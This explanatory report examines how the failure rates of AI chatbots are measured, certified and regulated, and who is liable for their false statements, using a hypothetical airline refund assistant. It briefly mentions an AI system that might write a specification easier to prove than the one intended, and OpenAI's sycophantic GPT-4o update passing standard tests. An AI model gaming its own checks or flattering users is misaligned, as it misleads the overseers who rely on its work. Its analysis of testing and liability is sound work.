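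This takes much more computation when replies are long. If a reply involves 20 choices between two wordings, it has about a million versions. When these are all equally likely, the software would have to check nearly all of them. The vendor also needs a rule that software can apply to each finished reply. The certificate covers only that exact prompt, so changing one word of the prompt means starting again.

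Testers have to sample to draw conclusions about many prompts. *Lumos* (2025) lets them describe a family of prompts, draws some at random and computes a bound with a stated confidence. Some of its certificates use 200 samples at 95% confidence. By the exact binomial bound, 200 samples without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million. The airline therefore can't learn much from the word "certificate" without knowing the sample size. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses imperfect automatic judges to certify models, warns that its results hold only relative to the calibration data, including any biases of the people who labelled it.

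The certificates can also stop holding when the questions change, as conformal guarantees do. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds above which a model may answer by itself, aiming to keep errors below 20%. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B passed, with an error rate of 10.8%. When the team reused a threshold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate was 30.8%. With a limit of 10%, the procedure certified none of the models on either set.

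### What Amazon's 99% refers to

AWS sells a product that applies formal logic to the text of a chatbot's replies. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says the checks compare natural-language content with a policy that the customer defines. For the airline, they might work like this:

1. Software translates the refund policy into logic, and the airline reviews the result. One rule might be that a ticket is refundable if and only if the fare is flexible, the airline cancelled the flight, or the passenger bought the ticket in the past 24 hours.
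2. When the assistant replies to a passenger, a language model translates the conversation into the same terms. For the ill passenger with a non-refundable ticket, this could give: not flexible, not cancelled, bought 504 hours ago, refundable.
3. A solver, which is a program that applies the rules of logic, finds that these statements contradict the policy. The airline can then block the reply and see which rule it broke.

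The solver's step is a real proof. When AWS launched the product, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS didn't name a test set there, and "up to" suggests the best result rather than the typical one. AWS still used the "up to 99%" figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

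Checks that recognise most correct replies may also fail to catch false ones. If the checks recognised 99% of correct replies, they would wrongly flag about 500 of the 50,000 the airline sends about refunds each month, but we still wouldn't know how many of the 137 false promises they would catch.

Solvers make mistakes much less than 1% of the time, so most of the error presumably comes from the translation. The translated policy might leave out an exception, such as one for tickets bought in the week before departure. The solver would then approve a false promise, with a valid proof that the promise follows the translated rules. Or the assistant might write "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket", and the translator might not recognise this as a promise of a refund. The solver can't detect either error because it receives only the translation.

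AWS acknowledges part of the problem in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which says the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined and introduces tools to help customers improve theirs. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) warns that the method can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions that need human judgement.

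For contractual purposes, the whole product is therefore a filter, and the airline should measure its miss rate on labelled replies as it would for any other filter. Its advantages over most filters are that it gives reasons staff can check and, once the translation is right, applies exceptions consistently, which the language models in SafePyramid often failed to do. If it makes different mistakes from the assistant, it could also be a better second layer than another copy of the assistant's model.

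### Proofs that AI writes

The software around a model is much easier to verify formally than the model itself, and AI is reducing the labour that such proofs require. In the past they took a great deal of expert work. The best-known example is the original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools.

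A language model can do much of this work because a separate program, called a proof assistant, checks every step. The proof assistant rejects any invalid attempt, however many the model makes, so nobody has to trust the model or read its reasoning. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to write proofs about the seL4 kernel.

AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a verifier for neural networks, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that had been developed for years, and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. These results come from testing, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

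The airline's gate is far smaller than an operating system. A vendor could ask an AI system to prove that, for every booking and every sequence of requests, total refunds never exceed what the passenger paid. If the specification covers overlapping requests, the proof would also rule out paying the same refund twice. The vendor could deliver the proof with the code, and the airline could check it on its own computers.

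Someone still has to decide what to prove. A gate that refuses every refund also satisfies that specification, so the airline needs another rule about when the gate must pay. If the specification contains the wrong limit, as in the earlier $500 example, the proof will succeed and the gate will enforce the wrong limit. An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof may choose a specification that is easier to prove than the one the airline intended. But a specification can be one page long even when the code runs to hundreds of lines, so the airline's lawyers and fare experts could realistically read the whole specification before they sign.

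## Who pays when a chatbot says something false

If the airline's assistant promises a refund the airline doesn't offer, the passenger who believed it will ask the airline for the money, since she has no contract with the vendor. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held companies responsible for what their chatbots told customers, and both rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Results have varied more when an AI tells one person something false about another. Google lost such a case in Munich, while OpenAI won one in the US state of Georgia, partly because it had warned users about possible errors.

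### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the difference. Air Canada refused because its policy excludes applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct policy.

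In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a false statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five.

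Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim people often attribute to the airline itself. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

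Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (By the tribunal's own itemised figures, the damages should have been C$670.88. It made two adding mistakes of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy. So the tribunal didn't decide whether written terms can override a chatbot's answer. The airline also didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the tribunal said so little about why Air Canada was negligent, and thinks the airline could have tried to show how it had trained and tested the chatbot.

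The chatbot may not have been a language model. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, from a Canadian law firm, points out that it may have given scripted replies based on keywords, and Sookman cites a report that Air Canada hadn't built it with AI. Moffatt's conversation also took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes a language model less likely. If a person wrote or approved the wrong sentence, it is fairly easy to call the airline careless. The tribunal didn't have to decide the harder question of whether an airline is careless if it tests a language model thoroughly and the model still makes a false promise once in 100,000 conversations.

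### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

A German case from 2026 is closer to the airline's situation because it definitely involved an AI chatbot. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, ran the chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles it gave them don't exist. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, which didn't require it to find a patient who had lost money.

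Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers weren't the company's own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities. The company also argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's web texts, which contained no such errors, and that customers know AI makes mistakes.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. As Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, the court attributed the chatbot's answers to the company that used it. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control, even if nobody could trace how it had reached a particular answer. The court also thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

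After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist. It also added a keyword filter that removed the word from replies. The court took this quick fix as evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the false answers before launch, especially since patients were bound to ask about qualifications.

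Aesthetify had to pay only €260 for the association's warning letter, plus the costs of the case. But the court ordered it not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case and *Moffatt* as an early sign that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed text on a website.

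An order like this requires the company to ensure that its chatbot never repeats the false claim. Aesthetify could come close to this by blocking one word, but that would also block true statements about other doctors who were specialists. German courts usually extend such orders to statements with the same essential content, so a reworded claim could still be a breach. The airline would have more trouble, because its assistant can't give correct refund advice without mentioning refunds. However, the court can impose a fine only if the company is at fault, so records of a well-tested filter might help at that stage, even though good intentions made no difference to the original ruling.

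The court didn't decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes the false answer with a leading question.

### Google's AI Overviews

Two weeks later, on 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ruled on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. Two affiliated publishers had found that a search for their shop's name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary beginning with "Yes". Google's search box had suggested adding the word. The summary linked the publishers to subscription traps and to companies they had nothing to do with. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that the first source the summary cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

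The publishers claimed that the summaries violated their rights as businesses. Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts hold search engines liable for the pages they link to only after someone reports an obvious violation, and Google wanted the same rule applied to its summaries. It also argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly.

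The judgment, LG München I (2026), classifies the summaries as Google's own statements. They had their own wording and structure, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court applied a form of liability that doesn't depend on fault. Readers could check the links, but that didn't protect Google, because the summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

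The court issued an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. The publishers had not asked for damages, and they lost on two smaller points. Google had to pay 80% of the court's costs. It had already replaced the disputed summaries, but the court wasn't satisfied, because Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty and its algorithms couldn't reliably rule out a repetition. Tuning alone can't reliably rule out a model repeating a false statement either.

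Google told Reuters that it would appeal the German ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). In its response, the company repeated that people can dig deeper and verify, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its generative system tells the public. Besides the Munich and Hamm decisions, he cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling on an AI Overview. The trend seems real, but the law is unsettled. The Munich order is provisional, the Hamm ruling is open to appeal, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, dismissing the claim because the summary wasn't false. The Munich court also left open whether Google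 has to check a summary before anyone complains, since the publishers had already complained twice.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement that fooled no one. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT said that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money, but Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. The journalist doubted the answer, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

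In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's terms warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't open the link he had sent, and he had a copy of the real complaint.

A second ground was fault. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew could make false statements. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable without fault, and it noted the company's efforts to reduce such errors. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Finally, he admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

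The warnings therefore mattered because of how they affected this reader. They did not take away any rights from Walters, who had never agreed to them. A warning under the airline's chat window would be less likely to have the same effect, because the assistant is the airline's official source of advice about its own rules, and passengers use it to avoid reading those rules. In Hamm, the court refused to assume that customers distrust chatbots. McMillan recommends warnings but adds that they may not fully protect a company.

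A warning could still help if it is specific and comes at the right moment. With a warning like "Your refund is confirmed only when it appears in your booking", a passenger knows where to look before she acts, whereas "AI can make mistakes" leaves her with nothing better to rely on than the chat. The airline could argue that the specific warning makes relying on the chat alone less reasonable, but no court in these cases has tested that argument.

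### American cases still under way

The largest sum so far comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. It sued Google in March 2025 because Google's AI had falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading about the supposed lawsuit. A letter served with the complaint put the company's losses in 2024 at $24.7 million.

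Google moved the case to federal court, but the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a judge sent it back to state court in January because Google had acted too late. That decision did not address whether Google is liable. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who believed the statement and acted on it, so OpenAI's victory over Walters is of limited use to Google.

Two other defamation claims against Google have survived an early stage at which judges decide only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true. In July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of a claim by James Keene go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit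 Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, and that such statements continued long after he told Google they were wrong.

If Keene proves that part, it could matter a great deal, because a company that has received a complaint about a specific false statement can no longer say it didn't know. Ordinary tuning also can't guarantee that the statement won't return. The airline therefore has a reason to route every complaint about refund advice to someone who can change the filter the same day.

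### Reasonable care and strict liability

Whether careful testing protects a company depends on the legal rule that the claimant uses:

| Legal route | What the claimant has to show | Does careful testing help the company? | Could it compensate a loss like Moffatt's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Yes | Yes |
| Contract | A promise that binds the company | No | Yes |
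| Order under German unfair competition law | A misleading statement that could affect a customer's decision | Only against later fines | No, it only stops the statement |
| Defamation in the United States | A damaging falsehood about the claimant, usually with fault | Yes | No |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused a listed kind of harm | Rarely | No |

Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

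The airline can apply this to the filter that catches 95% of its false refund promises. Stopping 130 of them a month saves $52,000 at $400 per claim, while checking the flagged replies costs about $6,800 at $40 per hour of staff time. An airline that didn't use the filter would have difficulty arguing that it was careful.

Raising the catch rate to 99% would save only about $2,000 more, but checking the extra flagged replies would cost another $32,000. By this formula, reasonable care doesn't require the stricter setting. Judges rarely do this calculation, and the $400 figure leaves out harm such as a missed funeral. Still, a company with a low, well-supported failure rate can meet the negligence standard, even though a single failure would break a promise of "never".

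Test records can also hurt a defendant. If the vendor's tests showed that the assistant usually gets one unusual fare class wrong, and the airline launched it anyway, a passenger with that fare would have strong evidence. The Hamm court's reasoning supports this, because it asked which questions a careful company would have expected. An airline that can show it tested the obvious refund questions and fixed the errors it found is in a much better position than Air Canada was, though it may still lose if the passenger can rely on a stricter rule.

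### Can the assistant bind the airline to a refund?

Claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract can lead to different damages for the same false statement. The ill passenger from the earlier example bought her non-refundable ticket for $400 three weeks before she asked about a refund. Damages for misrepresentation would put her where she would have been if the assistant had told the truth, which is still holding a non-refundable ticket. She could claim only what she lost by acting on the false answer, such as the chance to change her flight. Moffatt was in a stronger position because the chatbot's answer came before the purchase.

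But if the assistant's promise counts as a binding contract term, the airline owes her the $400. So the figure of $400 per false statement used so far is too high for some passengers and about right for others, depending partly on whether a chatbot can make a contract.

Companies have long made contracts through software. Sookman describes an American ruling from 1972 that bound an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed. In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission adopted the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which sets out similar rules for modern systems, including AI. It is a template for national legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it.

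Under the model law, the parties can agree whose action an automated system's output counts as. Otherwise, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The airline couldn't avoid this rule just because the output surprised it. But a customer can't rely on an action if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

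This exception works fairly well for the airline's cases. A passenger told that her $400 ticket is refundable has no reason to suspect a mistake, since many tickets are. But someone who spends an hour talking the assistant into a $1 million refund can't plausibly say she thought the airline meant it. The exception would also give some protection against the leading questions that the Hamm court set aside.

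Even then, the ill passenger might not have an enforceable contract. Courts in common-law jurisdictions, such as the United States and most of Canada, usually enforce a new promise only if the other side gives something in return, and she had already paid for her ticket. The airline's written terms may also rule out changes made in a chat. A promise that helps persuade someone to buy is much more likely to be binding.

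### What the new EU directive leaves out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if it took every care. It can't use a contract to exclude this liability towards the injured person, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

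The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. Its introductory text lists pure economic loss among the kinds of damage that don't trigger liability by themselves, so a passenger who loses only the price of a ticket still has to use national contract, consumer or negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

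The airline's assistant could still cause harm the directive covers. Suppose it tells a passenger with a nut allergy that a meal is safe, and the meal puts her in hospital. Her injury qualifies, but she would also have to show that a defective product caused it. The directive's introduction distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which isn't. A court would have to decide whether the false answer was a defect in the software or just wrong information. Calling it a defect seems more natural when the assistant generates its own answers, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

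Careful testing gives a manufacturer little protection here. The manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. A vendor would struggle to use this defence for a language model's false statements, since they are a well-known problem in the industry.

### Between the airline and its vendor

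A passenger will nearly always have a better claim against the airline than against the vendor. In *Moffatt*, the duty of care came from the commercial relationship between a service provider and its customer, which the vendor does not have with passengers. Aesthetify's outside developer was not a defendant in Hamm, and German unfair competition law made Aesthetify responsible for its contractor's conduct. OpenAI and Google faced claims because they ran the services that produced the false statements.

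In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that if a company is liable for what its human writers and sales staff say, exempting AI would reward the company for replacing them. This is a good reason for the airline to pay the passenger. Whether the vendor should then reimburse the airline is a separate question that depends mainly on their contract, which usually caps what the vendor can owe.

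California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out this defense for both the airline and the vendor, but the law creates no new liability. They can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame each other or someone else.

Suppose the vendor's faulty update makes the assistant wrongly tell 10,000 passengers that they can have a refund, and 1,000 of them act on it and win $400 each, so the airline pays $400,000. To recover the money, the airline needs an indemnity or proof that the update broke a promise in the contract. If the vendor promised only to tune the model on the refund policy and did so, it kept its promise. Exceeding a promised failure rate would break the contract, provided both sides had agreed how to count failures.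 The vendor will look for faults on the airline's side, such as an outdated policy document, extra fine-tuning on old chats or a disabled filter. Both sides need logs that show which version of the model, policy and filter produced each reply.

In cases of injury, the EU directive could complicate this by holding the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product. It also treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. An airline that heavily retrains a model might therefore be liable as a manufacturer, along with the vendor.

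### The risk of advertising a failure rate

A vendor can get into trouble over a failure rate before anyone suffers a loss. At least four large Texas hospitals used AI software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to summarise patients' conditions for staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, the same limit as in the airline's draft clause.

The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, in breach of the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated the rate correctly. The two sides settled in September 2024, and Pieces paid no penalty but accepted conditions for five years. If it advertises a measure of accuracy, it has to explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent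 auditor substantiate its claims. It also has to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the figure was wrong. To support it, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked cases with no severe errors, the same number as the airline's vendor. The definition of "severe" matters as much as the amount of evidence, because a company can lower its rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

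Despite the settlement, a vendor should still disclose its failure rate to the airline. The airline needs the number, and it is a strong selling point for a vendor that tested properly. The vendor should state it with the definition of a failure, the number of conversations tested, the confidence level, the person or model that checked the replies, and the version of the assistant. If a salesperson shortens this to "99.999% accurate", the vendor may have made a claim its evidence doesn't support.

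## What regulators require of AI behaviour

The main rules allow for some failures and mostly regulate how a company finds, limits and discloses them. They don't support the common assumption that a vendor must promise a model will never fail before it can sell to a regulated business.

### Acceptable risk and declared accuracy in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act mainly requires it to tell passengers that they are talking to an AI. If the airline used the same model to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs, Articles 9 and 15 would apply, mainly to the system's supplier.

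Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, but covers only those that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The supplier must judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Before the system goes on sale, the supplier must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Probabilistic thresholds imply that the law does not demand certainty. The airline's draft clause defines a failure and sets a limit of 10 per million, which is close to what the article describes.

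The Act doesn't specify the threshold. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, suppliers assess their own compliance, so they are the first to decide what is acceptable. An authority can later disagree and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The supplier must also declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This declaration could be the most useful part for a buyer, who can copy the figure into a warranty. But a buyer can learn little about rare failures from an average. A hiring tool with a declared accuracy of 99% could make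 10,000 errors in a million decisions, and most of them might affect the same group of applicants.

The word "appropriate" is also vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal duty it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that October they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

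The delay was a major reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause in regulation.

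Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether another round of preference fine-tuning would count as such a change, so a vendor that updates its model every few months shouldn't rely on this exemption for long. Even a careful manufacturer that complies with the Act can be liable for harm under the Product Liability Directive.

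### Safety engineering sets numbers

Some safety-critical industries do work to explicit failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It isn't a law, but regulators and industries in many countries rely on it. The levels apply to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high:

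| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

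Even the strictest of these targets, the one for catastrophic failures in large aircraft, allows a small probability of failure. American and European rules require such failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour or less. They add that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

The airline's assistant answers 23 passengers a minute, so its failure limit belongs in the right-hand column, not the middle one, which is for functions that are rarely needed. The limit of 1 failure in 100,000 conversations allows ten failures a month, or about one every 72 hours. That is roughly 1,400 times more than SIL 1 allows in the right-hand column, yet the same limit would fall at the strict end of SIL 4 in the middle column. Nobody would apply these levels to refund advice, which doesn't endanger anyone, but a vendor that called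 its chatbot "SIL 4 reliable" on the basis of a rate per conversation would badly mislead its customers.

Testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, as NASA researchers showed in 1993. Engineers can calculate such a rate for hardware because they know roughly how often each part breaks and can add backups that are unlikely to break at the same time. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever it meets a situation that its designers got wrong.

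For this reason, IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, regulate the development process. Developers write down every requirement, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test each requirement. At higher levels, they must do more checks, and someone independent must carry out more of them. For the most critical airborne software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Regulators accept evidence of a controlled process as grounds for confidence and don't ask for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence about the process could justify confidence that software meets the most demanding targets.

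It is hard to do the same for a trained model. No parameter in the airline's assistant corresponds to the rule about refunds for illness, so an engineer cannot trace the rule to a specific part of the model. The airline could easily test every line of code but would learn almost nothing, because the program that runs a language model performs the same kinds of multiplication for every reply. An engineer who changes one line of conventional software can usually work out which functions depend on it and retest those, but another round of tuning can shift parameters throughout the model and change replies on subjects that nobody meant to affect.

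Aviation's methods also have a record of decades of flights. Nobody has a comparable record linking a method of tuning a model to a failure rate, so "we followed our training process" is much weaker evidence from an AI vendor than from a maker of flight software. The airline's permission gate, however, is ordinary software, and a vendor could develop it to these standards if a customer were willing to pay.

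### Bank supervisors leave out generative AI

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for longer than most industries. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it, and monitoring it afterwards. It says banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data. It also states that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation.

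The guidance is not compulsory. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If the airline were a bank, the guidance would therefore cover neither its assistant nor its permission gate, and the bank would have to choose suitable controls for both under its general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, added that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

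The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the current administration's term, and covers uses such as payments and customer service. It suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much freedom it has, not by how advanced it is. By this measure, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, what the airline's assistant can do would matter more than which model it runs on.

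Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The framework does suggest that monitoring cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published a similar aid in September, with questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

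### Changing a medical device after approval

The evidence for a product's safety covers one version of it, but the maker wants to keep changing it. AI contracts face the same problem, and medical-device regulators have the most developed answer to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, which is again less than certainty. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

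This would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The agency's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes
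- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with criteria it has to meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms. The company couldn't release a version that failed the test. If it wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to go back to the FDA. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes don't require a new assessment if the supplier specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

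An airline and its vendor could borrow this arrangement by agreeing that the vendor can update fare rules after a short test but must repeat the full test after any new preference fine-tuning. However, such a plan detects only the problems its protocol tests for. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed the company's standard tests, so a plan built on those tests would have allowed it.

### Five hundred acne patients in Utah

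Regulators can also grant trust gradually. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their faces. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, they check only a weekly sample.

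Suppose the physicians find no errors at all. By the exact binomial bound, this is what the state could conclude with 95% confidence:

| Patients reviewed without an error | The true error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

With one error among the 500, the second limit would rise to about 0.9%. (Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave a slightly different plan in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, with about 500 patients in the second stage alone. Six hundred clean cases would give a limit of 0.5%.)

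These limits also indicate the risk at each stage. After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be almost 3%, so the next 400 patients might receive up to 12 wrong prescriptions before a physician reviewed them. After 500 clean cases, a further 10,000 patients might receive up to 60, and physicians would never see most of those. The design is sound because the number of people exposed grows with the evidence, but there is still little evidence about rare harms. If the AI gave one patient in 1,000 a cream that was unsafe for them, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients received one.

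The limits also depend on the reviewers catching every error, which is less likely if they see the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion. And the first people to sign up for an AI prescription may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

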